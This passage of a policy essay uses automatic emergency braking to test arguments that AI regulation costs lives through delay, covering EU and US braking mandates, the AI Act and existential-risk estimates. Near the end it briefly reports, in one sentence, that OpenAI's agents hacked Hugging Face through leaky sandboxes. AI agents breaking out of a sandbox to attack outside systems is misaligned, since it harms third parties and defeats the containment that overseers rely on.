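For AEB, we can estimate how many more people would die because of a delay. A rough estimate from the crash studies is that AEB in every American car would prevent about 1,300 deaths a year. If a rule had delayed every stage of the technology's spread by a year, from the first sales to the scrapping of the last car without it, the total loss would be one year of that full benefit, or about 1,300 lives. Those deaths would be spread over the decades it takes to replace the cars on the road.

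Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, makes a similar argument in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He says the requirements in the EU's AI Act will delay products and may burden small companies and open-source models most. He considers the requirements unnecessary because existing rules already cover high-risk uses. A new drug has to go through clinical trials however its developers found it, so he sees no need for a separate "AI drug safety". He thinks policymakers should apply the same safety standards whether or not a product uses AI.

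One of his examples is Waymo, whose driverless cars he says are 6.7 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injures someone. Another is breast cancer, where an eight-week delay in surgery raises the risk of death by 17 percent and a twelve-week delay by 26 percent. The Waymo figure is more relevant, because the cancer figures show that delaying surgery raises the risk of death, but not that AI would shorten the wait or that the AI Act would lengthen it.

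In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) also argues that delay causes deaths, and thinks self-driving cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year. But he blames the delay on drivers' illusion that they are better than average, which no change to AI law would correct.

Another worry is that lawmakers responding to imagined dangers may write rules that also cover useful products. The AI Act's definition of AI probably covers most new AEB systems, so it matters what the law requires of them.

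### Rules that require emergency braking

Governments have so far done more to spread AEB than to hold it back. The EU began with heavy vehicles. According to the German Federal Ministry of Transport's *Emergency braking systems*, the EU phased in AEB for certain trucks and buses between November 2013 and November 2018.

The European Union requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars and vans under *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation. The rules are enforced partly through type approval, the official check that a vehicle model meets safety rules before it may be sold. Since 6 July 2022, authorities have had to refuse approval to new models without AEB that detects obstacles and moving vehicles ahead. Since 7 July 2024, they have had to refuse registration to any new car or van without it. The requirement to detect pedestrians and cyclists came two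 years later, in July 2024 for new models and on 7 July 2026 for all new cars and vans. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) explains that manufacturers got more time for the more demanding features. LeCun was therefore right in April 2026 that every new car sold in the EU must have AEB, though the pedestrian requirement did not yet apply to some of them.

To be approved, a vehicle model must pass the tests in UN Regulation No 152, an international standard for AEB in cars and vans. The EU also requires that drivers can override the system, that switching it off takes a sequence of actions, and that it comes back on the next time the vehicle starts. The law does not specify which control must override the braking, so it would not necessarily rule out the change to the accelerator that French investigators recommended after the Paris taxi crash.

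The regulation defines AEB by what it does, not how it works, so a laser with a threshold and a camera with a neural network are equally acceptable if they pass. Williamson asks for this neutrality and could fairly cite AEB in support. But the example supports his view of how to write product safety rules, and gives no reason to do without them.

The Commission must also report by July 2027 on how widespread these systems are and whether they work as intended. That report may provide the first official evidence of what the European mandate has achieved.

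The American rule is stricter in places but has not yet taken effect. Congress ordered it in November 2021, and in 2024 NHTSA gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

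The carmakers' trade association asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) granted parts of the petitions but left the rule largely unchanged. The association's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The association sued in January 2025, and the next month the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

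On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is only a proposal, open for public comment for 60 days, so the 2029 deadline stands for now. The agency says the technology has progressed less than it expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

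Here the argument against delay favours regulation. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, called the extension an "unnecessary delay" that puts road users in danger in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). If the rule saves at least 360 lives a year, as NHTSA projects, a two-year delay would eventually lead to at least 720 more deaths, assuming carmakers improved nothing in the meantime. They will surely improve something, so the real number is probably lower. Systems rushed to meet the 2029 deadline might also brake too readily, and NHTSA has asked for data on false activations.

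Someone who prefers to leave technology to the market can point out that American carmakers adopted AEB before the rule required it. Streetsblog USA's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) notes that virtually all of them agreed in 2016 to install it. They made the agreement with NHTSA and IIHS. Practically every new passenger vehicle in the US had AEB by 2023, a year before the EU required it in every new car.

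This is good evidence that basic AEB could spread without a mandate, although a regulator helped bring about the agreement. It is weaker evidence that voluntary action is enough for the harder tasks of braking at high speeds and on dark streets. The 2025 models struggled with these tasks, and the US rule is mostly about them.

### What AI laws require of a braking system

The AI Act appears at first to treat a braking system with a trained network as high-risk. Since the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, its definition of a safety component has included any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The Act classes such a component as high-risk if it uses AI and belongs to a product that needs outside approval. Developers of high-risk systems normally have to meet detailed requirements on matters such as training data, documentation and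 human oversight.

However, most of this does not apply to cars. The Act's first annex lists EU product laws in two sections, A and B, and vehicle safety law is in Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in Section B products, mainly the classification rule, changes to other laws and, since July 2026, an article on testing in real-world conditions.

The requirements for high-risk systems can still reach cars indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* gives the text of an addition to the General Safety Regulation. The addition requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain technical rules on AI safety components. But it is in the regulation's article on automated vehicles, which can drive themselves for at least part of a journey, not the one on AEB. DATUREX's *Art. 107 AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the text, shows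 a similar addition to the general law on type approval. That addition might affect AEB one day, but even then the Commission would have a lot of discretion, because it would have to consider the requirements but not necessarily apply them.

The result is close to the separate rules for AI in cars that LeCun favoured in 2023. The 2026 amendments went further in that direction by moving machinery into Section B and postponing the high-risk rules for AI in products until August 2028.

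LeCun's medical examples differ from braking because medical devices remain in Section A, where the high-risk requirements apply, and software that reads mammograms will usually count as high-risk. Williamson's worry therefore applies here. The preamble to the 2026 amendments acknowledges that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments let the Commission limit some requirements where a product law already gives equal protection, which should reduce the overlap. Still, the fourth premise is more plausible for mammograms than for brakes, although LeCun gives a figure only for braking.

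LeCun's main complaint about the AI Act concerned general models. In December 2023 he wrote that the rules on foundation models, the large models on which developers build many applications, had been "Added late in the text". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of LeCun, disputed this in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, replying that the French government had raised the subject in May 2022. That date makes "late" a poor description of when the topic entered the negotiations, but it does not establish when the rules took their final form, and it is far from proof that LeCun lied. Marcus was criticizing LeCun's account of the law in general and did not discuss braking.

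Recent proposals to regulate the most advanced AI would not cover AEB either. Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), two months after LeCun called him "deluded" in the interview with Forlini. Amodei wants to require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most powerful models, and to let the government block risky training. Those companies do not include a supplier that trains a network to recognise cars and pedestrians.

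### A task that regulators can test

AEB has one job, and regulators can define success as a car traveling at 62 mph stopping before it reaches the target. They can repeat the test on every model and later check the results against police reports. Such a test is much harder to write for a general system that drafts contracts, writes software and operates a computer. Nobody can list in advance all the situations it will meet, and whether an action is harmful may depend on who asked for it and why.

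Testers can easily check whether a car brakes for a dummy, but even for automatic emergency braking, it is harder to show that the car will not brake needlessly, because tests cannot cover every harmless thing on a road. Volvo's engineers were already checking for needless braking in the 2000s, and NHTSA is still collecting evidence on it in 2026. If the problem is still unsettled for a system that only brakes, regulators should expect far more trouble with a general-purpose one.

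LeCun could agree with all of this, since he accepts rules for products but objects to rules for research. The history of AEB fits his distinction fairly well. Researchers developed convolutional networks without a safety regulator and did not need one, because a network on a laboratory computer cannot brake a car. The danger began when companies put the software into vehicles, and vehicle safety rules made sense then.

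The distinction is less clear once testing moves out of the laboratory. The European Union's new article on real-world testing allows member states to let developers test AI in cars on public roads before approval, but only under a plan agreed with the authorities. This is a reasonable rule about development. Research on general AI may put outsiders at risk much earlier. LeCun himself blamed leaky sandboxes when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A developer whose sandbox leaks can harm other people without selling them anything. The AEB example therefore supports leaving research alone when it can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but it offers little guidance on research that could harm outsiders.

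*Munk AI debate*, a blog post about the 2023 debate in which LeCun took part, criticises his general position without mentioning AEB. According to the post, LeCun argued that AI poses no existential risk because people will solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. The post compares this to city-wide fires, which are rare because fire departments and fire codes prevent them. A fire chief still has to treat such fires as a serious problem, even if their rarity allows an outside observer to call them a minor one.

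The comparison applies to brakes too, since carmakers have to look for false activations to keep them rare. But it cannot show that advanced AI is dangerous. The post's argument for that relies on a technical claim that LeCun's plan for building obedient human-level AI would fail. The post's author was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs, so someone can reject LeCun's view of the risk and still share some of his doubts about regulation.

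### From one kind of AI to another

General AI could be dangerous even if emergency braking were entirely beneficial. X-ray machines and nuclear reactors both produce radiation, but nobody would judge a reactor's safety by how many patients X-rays have helped. LeCun does not explicitly make this mistake. His April post answered people who doubted that AI does any good, and one real benefit is enough to refute them.

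The best remaining argument for the fourth premise is that general research has uses nobody foresees. LeCun's early convolutional networks read handwritten digits, and decades later such networks helped cars recognise pedestrians. A rule that slowed the early research could also have delayed pedestrian recognition, and rules on today's frontier models might delay something equally useful.

However, the loss would have been smaller than the 40 percent figure suggests, because Volvo's laser system achieved a similar reduction, apparently without a neural network. Slower research would probably have harmed pedestrian AEB more, but the measured benefit of pedestrian AEB is still small.

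Any such loss has to be weighed against the harm a rule might prevent. Suppose a rule delayed a technology as valuable as AEB by a year, and 1,300 Americans died as a result. If the rule also reduced the chance of a disaster killing a million people by more than 0.13 percentage points, it would on average save more lives than the delay lost. *Munk AI debate* puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10 percent. On that estimate, even a slightly effective rule would justify the delay. LeCun presumably thinks the chance is so small that hardly any rule could. Crash statistics cannot settle that disagreement, because they don't show how likely such a disaster is.
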